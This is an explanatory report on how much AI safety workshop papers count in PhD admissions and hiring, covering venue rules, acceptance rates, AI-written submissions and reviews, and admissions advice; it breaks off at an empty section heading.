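# How much workshop papers count for AI safety PhD admissions and hiring

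## What a workshop paper is, and who reads it on an application

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its technical work belongs to machine learning, a field that publishes mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The three conferences that matter most here are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, in which a central pool of reviewers helps decide which papers enter the proceedings. Each also hosts dozens of workshops, one-day meetings on narrower topics with their own organisers and reviewers.

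Students often get a paper into a workshop before they get one into a main track. A workshop paper helps an application for a PhD place or a job in AI safety, mainly as evidence that the applicant can carry a research project through to a written result. The usual comparisons are with a main-track paper, a preprint on arXiv (a public server where researchers post papers without peer review) and a post on the Alignment Forum (a moderated site for AI alignment research, whose posts also appear on LessWrong). A workshop paper counts for less than a main-track paper, though readers who know the field can judge the work itself, whatever the venue. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of the question, so the evidence here comes from conference records, admissions advice and statements by people who hire.

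### How a workshop is run

To propose a workshop, a group of researchers writes a few pages on the topic, speakers and schedule, and the conference's workshop chairs choose which proposals to accept. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, and ICLR accepted 40 of 135, a number set by the rooms available in the venue. ICML's two chairs chose 44 of 247 without outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they first narrowed the pool to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then made the remaining cuts partly on their own scientific taste.

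These figures measure competition among organisers to host a workshop. The chairs choose the workshops before anyone submits papers to them, so the figures don't show how hard it is for an applicant to get a paper accepted. That varies from one workshop to the next.

Safety papers are also scattered across many workshops with narrow titles. ICML's call for proposals uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too broad to make a proposal stand out. The 2026 programme accordingly had workshops on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment and failure modes in AI agents. Someone reading a CV may well know the conference but not the workshop.

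Once a conference approves a workshop, the organisers write the call for papers, recruit reviewers and decide what to accept, subject to the conference's rules. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers. Organisers and their PhD students may not submit to the workshop. All submissions go through OpenReview, a website most machine-learning conferences use for submissions and reviews.

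Workshop reviewers are volunteers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written a paper in the field to review submissions. A reviewer may therefore know the topic better than a main-track reviewer would, or may be a student who has written only one paper. Some researchers argue that specialist workshops now give better reviews than the overloaded conferences do. But the workshop review process is usually less thorough. At NeurIPS, main-track authors can respond to their reviewers before the decision, and at ICLR they can also revise the paper, whereas the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 told authors there would be no rebuttal phase.

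Workshop papers also vary in length, from two-page notes to papers as long as a conference submission. In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took short papers of up to 4 pages and long ones of up to 9, which is also the limit for a main-track submission to NeurIPS. The Combining Theory and Benchmarks workshop at ICML 2026 had three sizes, of 2, 4 and 8 pages. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, encourages tracks for work that falls short of a full conference paper, such as a modest theoretical result or a re-analysis of somebody else's experiment. These tracks are meant partly as a way in for people outside the usual publishing circuit.

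### What "non-archival" means

Most of these workshops are non-archival, meaning they have no formal proceedings. The work still counts as unpublished, so the author can usually also submit it to a conference or journal. The Philosophy Meets Machine Learning workshop at ICML 2026, for example, explicitly allowed authors to submit the same work elsewhere afterwards or at the same time. All NeurIPS workshops are non-archival.

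NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to its main track and to a non-archival workshop. ICML exempts workshops without published proceedings from its ban on dual submission, and ICLR exempts workshop papers and arXiv preprints. A student therefore gives up very little by sending early work to a workshop first. ICLR also requires its workshops to make accepted papers public on OpenReview, while NeurIPS leaves that choice to the organisers.

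There are exceptions. BlackboxNLP, a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, had an archival track in 2025. Papers in that track went into the published proceedings, so a student who picked it by mistake could not have published the paper anywhere else.

In its guidance to organisers, NeurIPS also says that work from the main conference should not reappear in a workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), by contrast, invited papers already accepted to the ICML main track. Before submitting, it is safest to read both the workshop's call and the dual-submission policy of wherever the paper is meant to go next.

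### Why the label is ambiguous

Because the rules allow so much, papers reach workshops by different routes. Matthew Jagielski describes three common ones in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, which he wrote for a student. He expects the page to reflect norms in machine-learning privacy and security, the communities he had in mind, but "probably not far beyond that".

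Jagielski writes that workshop papers are most often preliminary work, with a full version to follow. Researchers submit them to get early feedback, or just to have an excuse to go to the conference. The full version can take a long time. Jagielski had a paper at a 2020 workshop, and its full version was still not online when he wrote.

Other papers go no further than a workshop. Sometimes the workshop is a good one and the authors are happy to leave the paper there. In other cases, conferences kept rejecting the paper, another group published the idea first, or the authors work in industry and don't need another publication on their CVs. The release of ChatGPT meant that one of his own papers needed more experiments to interest a conference, so the authors decided to leave it as a workshop paper.

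Some workshop papers are short versions of work that a conference is reviewing or has already accepted, and their authors submit them so that a particular community will see the work. The Actionable Interpretability workshop had a separate track for papers from the ICML main conference and did not put them through a second round of peer review.

A CV line that reads "workshop at ICML 2025" could refer to four pages of early results, a finished paper that three conferences rejected, or a main-track paper being presented a second time. The reader can't tell which without opening the paper or looking up its history, but the applicant can say which in a few words.

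### Four ways to put research in front of readers

The same research can appear in all four formats, and often does. The formats differ in who checks the work before it appears, how long the check takes and where the work ends up.

| Format | Who checks it first | Rough wait | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum post | Moderators control access; readers comment afterwards | Hours to days | Alignment Forum and LessWrong |
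| arXiv preprint | arXiv's moderators screen it, without peer review | Usually days | arXiv |
| Workshop paper | The workshop's volunteer reviewers | About a month | OpenReview or the workshop's website |
| Main-track paper | Conference reviewers, overseen by a senior "area chair" | Three to five months per attempt | Conference proceedings, often with public reviews |

Posting a preprint on arXiv became a little harder on 21 January 2026, when first-time submitters began to need an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). arXiv also bans people for a year if they submit papers they have not read, though The Next Web points out that this rule won't catch papers that are fluent and wrong. An endorsement shows that someone vouched for the author, but it is very weak evidence that the results are correct.

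arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it will consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference. This matters particularly to people who write conceptual work on safety. arXiv does not regard workshop review as rigorous enough, so a student whose survey or position paper has been accepted only at a workshop can't post it in arXiv's computer science section. The Alignment Forum or LessWrong is then the more realistic outlet.

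The waits in the table come from published timetables. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the deadline for workshop papers and required decisions by 29 September. For its 2027 workshops, ICLR suggests 1 February and requires decisions by 26 February. Main-track review is much slower, and a rejected paper has to start again at another venue. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, papers were due on 6 May and authors heard back on 24 September. ICLR has posted two slightly different main-track timetables for 2027, both with about twelve weeks between deadline and decision.

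Decision dates matter for PhD applications because many American programmes close in early or mid December. A student who finished a project in August 2026 could have had a NeurIPS workshop acceptance by the end of September. If the same student sent the paper to the ICLR main track, the decision would come on 9 or 16 December, which may be too late to include in the application. Some applicants therefore have only a workshop paper because of timing rather than any weakness in their work.

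A main-track paper also usually takes more work than a workshop paper. ICLR warns first-time submitters that a typical paper takes significantly more work than a course project, and asks them to keep working and submit the next year if they're unsure theirs is ready.

### Who reads the application

ICLR's organisers gave one reason an application reader might care about a paper's venue when they explained the conference's submission policies for 2027. They listed helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grants among the purposes of peer review. The true impact of research may take years to show, and acceptance serves as an "intermediate quality signal" until then.

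They were describing their main track, and the conference's rules for 2027 distinguish between main-track and workshop papers. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author has previously published at a major venue. The list of major venues includes conferences and journals but no workshops, so a student who has published only workshop papers still counts as having no major publication.

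How much a reader leans on such signals probably depends on what else they have to go on. Four kinds of reader matter here.

An admissions committee is a group of academics who review a department's PhD applications. Many of its members work in other areas, and they may have only a few minutes for each file. They will probably recognise "NeurIPS" but not know which of its 102 workshops are good.

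A prospective supervisor is the academic who would take the student on. In some systems the supervisor effectively decides who is admitted, and in others they argue for a candidate to the committee. They are the academic reader most likely to open the paper and to know the workshop, and perhaps its organisers.

Hiring managers fill particular jobs at AI companies, research non-profits and government institutes. They need someone who can do the work, which may be mostly engineering, so they divide their attention among papers, code, work tests and references.

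Programme mentors are experienced researchers who choose fellows for programmes such as MATS and guide them through a safety project lasting several months. For its theory track, MATS puts less weight on a fellow's background than on demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally documented in "written output we can read". Both a workshop paper and a good forum post fit that description.

### How to list it on a CV

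The entry should name the workshop as well as the conference, as in "Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025", not just "NeurIPS 2025". The short form falsely implies that the paper was accepted to the main track, and anyone in the field can check this in a minute. Conferences and workshops make the same distinction. The NeurIPS 2026 LaTeX template, which authors use to typeset their papers, has separate settings for main-track and workshop papers. In its *Call for Papers*, the AI for Science workshop asks authors to label their papers as accepted at the "AI for Science workshop (ICML 2026)", a label that also works on a CV.

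If a conference later accepts the full version, the conference paper becomes the main entry, with the workshop in a note beneath it. Listing them as two publications makes one project look like two. While a paper is under review, ICML forbids authors to advertise it as an ICML submission, and NeurIPS asks that public versions not say "Under review at NeurIPS". On a personal website, writing only "under review" complies with both policies.

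A link to OpenReview doesn't show that a conference accepted the paper. Once decisions are out, ICLR makes every submission, including rejected ones, public with its authors' names. NeurIPS lets authors make their rejected papers public on OpenReview, marked as rejected.

Preprints and forum posts belong under a heading of their own. Philosophers debated this in the comments on *CV Do's and Don'ts* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One commenter warned that readers feel misled when they find other material in the publications section, and suspect the applicant of padding it. Another, 25 years past a PhD, told a graduate student not to list such material there: "Being publicly available is NOT the same as being published." Philosophy is stricter than machine learning about what counts as a publication, so this advice applies only in part.

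## What workshop acceptance records show

A workshop acceptance is evidence of a paper's quality only if the reviewers also rejected weaker papers. If a workshop accepted every submission, the line on the CV would show that the applicant had finished a paper and submitted it on time, which is useful to know but isn't a judgment of the work. The acceptance rate is therefore the first thing to check.

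### How many papers get in

Workshops close to AI safety can be fairly easy to get into. In 2024, the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 of 143 submissions (65%). A workshop on evaluating language models accepted 188 of 244 as posters (77%), according to its *accepted papers* page. Both rates are more than double those of the main conferences. In 2026, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions (26.6%), and ICLR reports a rate of 27.4%. Two workshops are a small sample, though, and others may be stricter.

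A conference's acceptance rate depends on which papers are counted. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, which is 39% of those papers but 27% of all submissions. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how hard it is to get in, because authors often withdraw a paper after seeing bad reviews.

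In 2025, NeurIPS piloted a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. NeurIPS gives the acceptance rate as about 8%, or 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered. ICLR's method, which counts all submissions, would give about 6%, because the track received nearly 700. The organisers attribute the low rate partly to their strategy for the pilot, so it reflects how many papers they wanted as much as how good the submissions were.

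| Venue | Accepted | Submitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on evaluating language models | 188 | 244 | 77% |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2024 | 93 | 143 | 65% |
| ICLR 2026 main track | 5,355 | 19,525 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 main track | 6,552 | 24,661 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 position papers | 40 | nearly 700 | about 6% |

The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted more than 25% of its 801 submissions. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, or about 25% of submissions, which is slightly lower than the acceptance rate at ICML itself. But the workshop also accepted papers as virtual posters, a new tier for work that met its standard but didn't fit in the room. An applicant who had a physical poster could reasonably say so on a CV, since that was presumably the more selective tier.

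Acceptance rates also don't show who was competing. In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a conference or journal had already accepted, but it had dropped that rule by 2026. An undergraduate's first project was then competing with work that had already passed main-track review, so the workshop's 2024 and 2026 acceptance rates aren't quite comparable.

### More papers, and more of them written by AI

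The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Some of the increase is due to the growth of a young field, and some is probably due to AI tools that make papers much quicker to produce. The three program chairs, all specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. To measure how much of the text AI had written, they ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector.

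NeurIPS (2026) used the same detector, Pangram, on its position papers and explains how it works in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word.

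The detector measures writing style, so its score doesn't show whether the experiments were sound or whether an AI agent ran them. It will give a high score to a careful researcher who lets a language model write up good results, and a zero to a bad paper written by hand.

Pangram seems to be accurate on style alone. NeurIPS cites audits, some internal, that found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The track's chairs also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored 50% or more. Then they had a language model change ten short human-written passages in various ways. Pangram never flagged proofreading, light copy-editing, or any passage in which AI had written 20% or less.

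Ten passages is not many, though, and the scores depend heavily on the settings. When the chairs shrank the windows to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also made Pangram worse at recognising papers that ChatGPT had written in full. Pangram scores are too unreliable to justify accusing one student, but they are good enough for comparing large groups of papers.

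Before reviewing began in 2026, the workshop's chairs used Pangram to flag abstracts that looked heavily AI-written, and a second program to flag references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 papers, turning them down without sending them to reviewers. The screen was lenient and caught only papers with an incomprehensible abstract or blatantly invented citations.

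Reviewers did most of the filtering, and they seem to have done it reasonably well. In over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-written. Rejected papers had much higher scores, and heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted. Some reviewers may have just disliked the style. Even so, a spotlight is clearly better evidence than an ordinary acceptance, and an applicant who has one should mention it.

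Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Over the same period, the share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. (The first author is usually the one who did most of the work.) Both groups of papers looked more AI-written than average. A solo paper used to be fairly clear evidence that someone could carry out a project, but a reader may now want to see the code or ask some questions first, even when the student really did work alone.

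AI has changed reviewing as well. In 2024 almost every review looked human-written. By 2026 Pangram flagged at least some of the text as AI-written in half the reviews, and all of it in 17%. These scores are less precise than the ones for papers because reviews are short.

AI-written reviews also gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers with both kinds of review, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. Because the comparison is between reviews of the same paper, the difference can't be explained by AI-written reviews going to better papers. It doesn't show whether the language model inflated the scores or whether people who delegate their reviewing would give higher scores anyway. Either way, a weak paper has a better chance of acceptance if it gets one of these reviews.

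Main conferences also have trouble with AI-generated text. ICLR ran two detectors on its 2026 reviews and told the senior reviewers which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely AI-generated. NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, for breaking that track's rule against AI-written text.

### How much an acceptance should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the effect of selectivity easier to see. Here it gives the chance that a paper is strong, once the reader knows that a venue accepted it:

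P(strong | accepted) = P(accepted | strong) × P(strong) / P(accepted)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a workshop receives 100 papers, 30 of them strong, and accepts 70, including all the strong ones. The chance that an accepted paper is strong is then 30 out of 70, or 43%. A more selective venue accepts only 25 of the same 100 papers, 15 of them strong. It rejects half the strong papers, but the chance that an accepted paper is strong rises to 15 out of 25, or 60%.

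A reader who knew only that the paper existed would put the chance that it is strong at 30%. The workshop acceptance raises that modestly, to 43%. Acceptance at the selective venue raises it to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that the paper is weak. An expert could easily learn more from reading the paper for ten minutes than from either acceptance.

In this example, the workshop rejected no strong papers, so a rejection there would be strong evidence against the paper. The selective venue rejected 75 papers, 15 of them strong, so a paper it rejected still has a 20% chance of being strong, not far below the reader's initial estimate of 30%. Having a workshop paper but no main-track paper is therefore only weak evidence against a candidate, particularly if they never submitted to a main track.

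But acceptances are worth less because readers rarely see workshop rejections. The example workshop accepts 40 of the 70 weak papers, so a weak paper has a 57% chance of acceptance. If its author sends it to three such workshops that decide independently, it has a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's chairs have suggested publishing authors' names on all submissions, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. That would give people a reason not to submit work they can't defend.

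Growth in submissions can also lower the share of accepted papers that are strong. Suppose another 100 papers arrive, all of them weak. If the workshop still accepts 70% of submissions, it takes 140 papers, of which 30, or 21%, are strong. If it keeps to 70 places and its reviewers still find every strong paper, the share stays at 43%. A fixed number of places may therefore protect the value of an acceptance better than a fixed standard that reviewers struggle to apply.

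### Main-track review is noisy too

The selective venue in the example rejects half of the strong papers, and reviewing at real conferences is also inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 submissions, and they disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. They would have disagreed on about 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, so the reviewing was only modestly better than chance.

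Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, but accepted only about one in seven of those the other rejected. An experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave a similar result. This evidence is old, and NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since, so the review process may have become either more consistent or less.

The experiment shows that main-track acceptance involves a good deal of luck. If NeurIPS rejected a student's paper and a workshop then accepted it, a different NeurIPS committee might have accepted it for the main track. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the committees' decisions were, since two committees could agree and both be wrong.

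Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on workshops, but in 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested workshop review in another way. With the organisers' agreement, it submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to an ICLR workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored well enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it, as arranged beforehand.

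The test was small, and people at Sakana had chosen the three papers from a larger batch. They also judged that none of the three was good enough for ICLR's main track. Still, one machine-written paper was accepted, and AI agents have since become far better at running experiments and writing them up. A workshop acceptance alone is no longer good evidence that the author can do either. arXiv refuses to count workshop review for position papers and surveys, which reflects a similar doubt about how much workshop reviewers check.

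### Papers in bulk

Some people now produce so many workshop papers that the number on a CV is nearly meaningless. *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* (Landymore, December 2025) summarises a Guardian report on Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate who claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year. NeurIPS was hosting 89 of them. Zhu runs Algoverse, which charges high-school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online research course. The students are expected to submit their work to AI conferences, and many of them are Zhu's co-authors.

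Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to so many. Farid suspected the work was "just vibe coding", meaning that AI tools had done the programming with little human care. Landymore reports that Zhu would not say whether AI had written the papers. Zhu said his teams used standard tools such as spellcheck, and sometimes language models to copy-edit or clarify the text.

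A paper described as accepted at NeurIPS can be a workshop paper. Algoverse (2025), a company, announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, and described the conference as the most prestigious in the field. The announcement then listed the papers by workshop. Nine appear under two workshops each, which the rules for non-archival work generally allow, so a reader counting lines on CVs would count those nine projects twice.

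Two of the papers were spotlights at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and another workshop chose one of those two for a talk, so specialists evidently thought they were good. But a reader can't tell from an acceptance what any one student did. One paper on the list has eleven student authors, all of whom can put it on their CVs. An applicant in that position needs to say which part was theirs, and ideally have a supervisor who can confirm it.

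Algoverse also says that authors from the previous year went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. It doesn't compare them with similar students who had no workshop paper, and students who can pay for a research course may have other advantages. Acceptance records can't answer the question either, because they show how organisers choose papers, not how much the people reading applications value them.

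## What admissions figures and advice say about PhD applications

*AI safety technical research*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the most specific public estimate of how much a workshop paper helps a PhD applicant. 80,000 Hours thinks an applicant would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML to get into a top-20 machine-learning programme.

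By that estimate, a workshop paper helps but isn't enough by itself. Presumably the workshop paper shows that the applicant can lead a small project, and the conference paper shows that they have worked with people who publish at the top level.

### Where the benchmark came from

80,000 Hours credits Charlie Rogers-Smith, whose 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, has almost the same sentence. Rogers-Smith wrote that applicants need those two papers, "very roughly", for "a decent shot" at a top-20 programme, and that the bar is higher for the top 10. If both papers give an applicant only a decent shot, these programmes probably turn down many people who have them.

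Rogers-Smith doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure, but he says he copied parts of the guide from seven other people, including Adam Gleave, who had been involved in PhD admissions at Berkeley. Gleave (2020) writes in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* that applicants are extremely unlikely to get into a top-5 programme without at least one publication, but he doesn't say whether a workshop paper would count. Gleave also reviewed the 80,000 Hours article, so the three guides amount to the opinion of one small group of well-informed people rather than three independent estimates.

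The benchmark is also getting old. Rogers-Smith wrote his guide in May and June 2022, and the 80,000 Hours version, still online in August 2026, seems to date from 2023. Nobody appears to have published an updated figure. The standard has probably risen since then, because many more students now have a workshop paper. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone grew more than fivefold between 2024 and 2026.

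*Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026) hints at the same trend outside computer science. In it, an adviser of undergraduate mathematics projects writes that summer research programmes used to be mainly for gaining experience, but that there is now more of an expectation that students will have publications. The adviser also wonders whether proofs produced with AI help still demonstrate the qualities an admissions committee wants.

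Even in 2022, Rogers-Smith thought that getting two publications before the final year of an undergraduate degree was somewhat difficult and took some luck. He suggested that applicants who are not admitted spend a year or more as a research assistant and apply again.

### An older table of admission chances

In 2018, a student admitted to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities wrote a guide to PhD applications in deep learning. It is too old to describe current admissions, but it gives percentages, and Rogers-Smith recommends it.

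The student ranked recommendation letters first and research experience second, and measured research experience by publications, author position and the prestige of the conference. A second author gets credit for perhaps a quarter to half of the work. Readers discount third and later positions, but a third-author paper looks very good alongside a couple of first-author ones because it shows the applicant can work in a team. This agrees fairly well with the later benchmark.

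The guide mentions workshops only as preparation. It compares a student who has published at NeurIPS with one who has published at a less prestigious conference. A supervisor can start the first student on a project for next year's NeurIPS, while the second might need to publish at a workshop or an easier conference first. A supervisor who thinks this way will treat a workshop paper as a sign of how much training the student still needs.

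The guide also estimates the chance of admission to one unnamed top programme for applicants with different profiles. The estimates below are all for applicants with personal connections, such as a referee who knows a possible supervisor at the university.

| Undergraduate university | Publications | Strong letters | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1 to 3 | At least 1 | 38% |
| Top 4 | 1 to 3 | At least 1 | 14% |
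| Top 20 | 2 to 4 | At least 1 | 21% |
| Below the top 20, and not the best in its country | More than 4 | At least 2 | 5% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The student had statistics on universities and publications, but based the figures for letters and connections on conversations with people who had been admitted. Measuring how much a strong letter helps would also require knowing how many rejected applicants had one. The table doesn't separate workshop papers from conference papers either, so it can't show how replacing one with the other would affect an applicant's chances.

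The large gap between the top and bottom rows still suggests that, at this programme, extra papers didn't come close to making up for a less famous university. Eight years ago, before ChatGPT, the guide also warned of "publication inflation", meaning that a single publication loses value as more applicants have one.

### What a large data set can show

Better data exist on research experience than on papers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications, in all subjects, to one large public university in the United States between 2013 and 2023. The university accepted 15% of them. Applicants who had been through an organised undergraduate research programme were 8.1 percentage points more likely to be admitted, after adjusting for grades, test scores, previous university and several other factors.

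The 8.1-point difference is large against a base of 15%. In the same model, one extra point of undergraduate GPA was associated with a gain of 14.1 points, and a degree from a top-25 university with a gain of 11.7. But research programmes select students who would have been strong applicants anyway, so the experience itself may account for only part of the difference.

The model has no variable for publications, so it can't separate the value of doing research from the value of publishing it. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) mentions prestigious publications as an indicator of research potential but focuses on applicants' previous universities and personal backgrounds.

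### What professors and departments ask for

No single publication benchmark fits every PhD applicant. Julian McAuley, who runs a machine-learning lab at UC San Diego, expects more publications from applicants with a master's degree than from undergraduates. In *Advice to Prospective Students*, he writes that applicants with a master's almost have to have published one or two papers in the venues where his lab publishes, and that he will evaluate them mainly on their publication record. He expects undergraduates to have relevant project experience, "if not published work". About 120 applicants select his lab in a typical year, and he makes five or six offers.

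A workshop paper would therefore put an undergraduate a little ahead of what McAuley asks for. Someone with a master's and the same paper would probably fall short, unless McAuley's lab publishes at that workshop. Gleave likewise says that programmes in general expect applicants with a master's to have significant research experience, including some publications.

Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown who has read thousands of applications, expects less of undergraduates. In *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, which he wrote in 2021 and 2022, he says that a non-trivial result at a serious, peer-reviewed venue definitely helps but that most undergraduates won't have one. He was writing about computer science as a whole, though, and AI had so many applicants that professors in the field were as selective as if their university were one tier higher.

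Krishnamurthi suggests checking whether a venue is serious by looking at who else publishes there. It's a good sign if they resemble the professors you're applying to rather than other applicants. A workshop where established safety researchers present new work should pass this test, while one that consists mostly of student projects might not, even if both are at NeurIPS.

He adds that even a publication at a legitimate venue may not mean much, because a professor will want to know what the applicant did. Someone who led the thinking gets more credit than someone who only wrote some scripts.

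People who read applications disagree about whether papers or letters matter more. In *Admission Notes*, a professor at the University of Massachusetts who has looked at more than 1,000 applications ranks papers at major international conferences first and letters second, and considers papers at local conferences no help. Gleave also ranks publications above letters, while the 2018 guide ranks letters higher. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, since a good letter usually describes the work that went into a paper.

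Departments tend to be vaguer. Georgia Tech's *Admissions* page for its machine-learning PhD lists academic performance, relevant work experience, the statement of purpose and letters of support. It doesn't list publications, but it counts independent research projects towards academic performance. A workshop paper could count there, and could also be mentioned in the statement and the letters. Another machine-learning professor at Massachusetts tells people who email him that he can rarely judge them from just a CV or a link to a paper. A professor at the University of Oregon says he looks at the entire application, from coursework to letters.

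Reviewing an entire application can still be quick. A colleague of Gleave's at Berkeley spent an average of about eight minutes on each 20- to 30-page application and suspected that most reviewers spent less. In *phd admissions*, a professor with 150 to 200 applicants to consider describes a first pass that allows 5 to 20 seconds for the CV, including publications, and about a minute for each letter. With three letters, that's at least nine times as long on the letters as on the CV. Nobody can judge a workshop paper in 20 seconds, so at this stage the reviewer sees only a line on the CV with a conference's name in it.

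### What safety researchers look for in students

Few professors who supervise safety research seem to say publicly how they weigh papers. Those who do tend to talk about the topic and the work more than the venue.

David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto has focused since 2023 on problems related to artificial general intelligence, such as models' incentives to deceive people. He takes about one graduate student a year. In *How to join my research group*, he writes that pretty much all the students he admits "have already done closely related research", and concedes that this partly defeats the purpose of graduate school. A workshop paper on deception in language models might well help an applicant to his group more than a main-track paper on an unrelated subject, though he doesn't make that comparison.

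David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, invites prospective students to email him a CV and links to "any papers that represent your research interests". The Bau Lab page doesn't ask for papers from a particular venue. Chris Wendler (2025), an interpretability researcher at the same university, says in *Prospective students and collaborators* that he will answer collaboration requests only if they include a work sample. He suggests two to eight hours of experiments and a short report on one of his topics. His rule is for collaboration, not PhD admission, but it suggests that a small piece of relevant work can get a specialist's attention even if no venue has accepted it.

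Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, asks applicants to fill in an interest form and apply through the department. He gives no criteria of his own. On his website, he lists his journal papers and conference papers under separate headings, but groups his workshop papers with preprints under "Workshop & arXiv".

### Why the project can matter more than the acceptance

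To get a workshop paper, a student usually has to spend months on a project with someone more experienced. That person can then write a recommendation letter about the project, which may help the application more than the paper does.

A supervisor can describe in a letter who had the idea, who found the bug and who kept going when the first experiment failed, which a CV entry can't show. The 2018 guide gives an invented example of a good letter, in which a PhD student expects a piece of code to take three weeks and the applicant finishes it in one, to a very high standard. A future supervisor can learn from a story like that what it would be like to work with the applicant, even if the workshop rejected the paper.

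Referees need to have seen the applicant's work first-hand, so a famous co-author who barely knows the student will have little to say. In *Joining us*, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon offers to write PhD letters for students she has worked with directly, for example by meeting regularly about a project. One MIT lab explains on its *Prospective Students* page that it won't assess applications in advance because their strength depends on the letter writers' assessment, which applicants don't see.

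It also matters whether the reader trusts the referee. Krishnamurthi calls admissions "a process of trust" and gives much more weight to strong praise from a colleague whose standards he knows than from a stranger. Xiang and colleagues found that applicants did slightly better when a referee had a higher h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work. Rylan Schaeffer was accepted by Stanford and one MIT department after several rounds of applications. In *Advice on PhD Applications* (2021), he credits both offers to having a professor at each who badly wanted him, and strongly doubts he would have got in otherwise.

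A referee from within AI may be especially useful to people moving in from another subject. Xiang and colleagues found that applicants who changed fields had somewhat lower chances of admission, and that a referee from the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. That result was statistically significant on two of their measures but not on the main one. A physicist who writes a workshop paper with a machine-learning researcher gets this kind of referee even if the paper is weak.

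Safety projects outside universities don't always lead to a suitable recommendation letter. Gleave warned in 2020 that mentors at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams for short projects, were often not in a good position to write one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a post aimed at people finishing programmes such as MATS, warned that applicants may struggle to get a good offer without clear evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers who have mentored them. Applicants may want to ask who would write their letter before they join a project.

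Letters also have weaknesses, and this is the best argument for giving weight to the acceptance too. *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2024) argues that committees struggle to trust letters and want direct evidence of research, and that published papers are often the only such evidence in the file. The problem is presumably worse for applicants whose referees the committee doesn't know. Peer review gives these applicants a judgment from someone outside their own university. A main-track acceptance is much stronger evidence than a workshop acceptance, given how many submissions some workshops accept.

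A recommendation letter can also describe a finished project whose paper is still under review. This helps because, as Rogers-Smith points out, publications that come out after the application is submitted won't count. A Berkeley PhD student on a 2021 panel about AI safety advised applicants to ask their referees to describe such projects.

### How selection differs between countries

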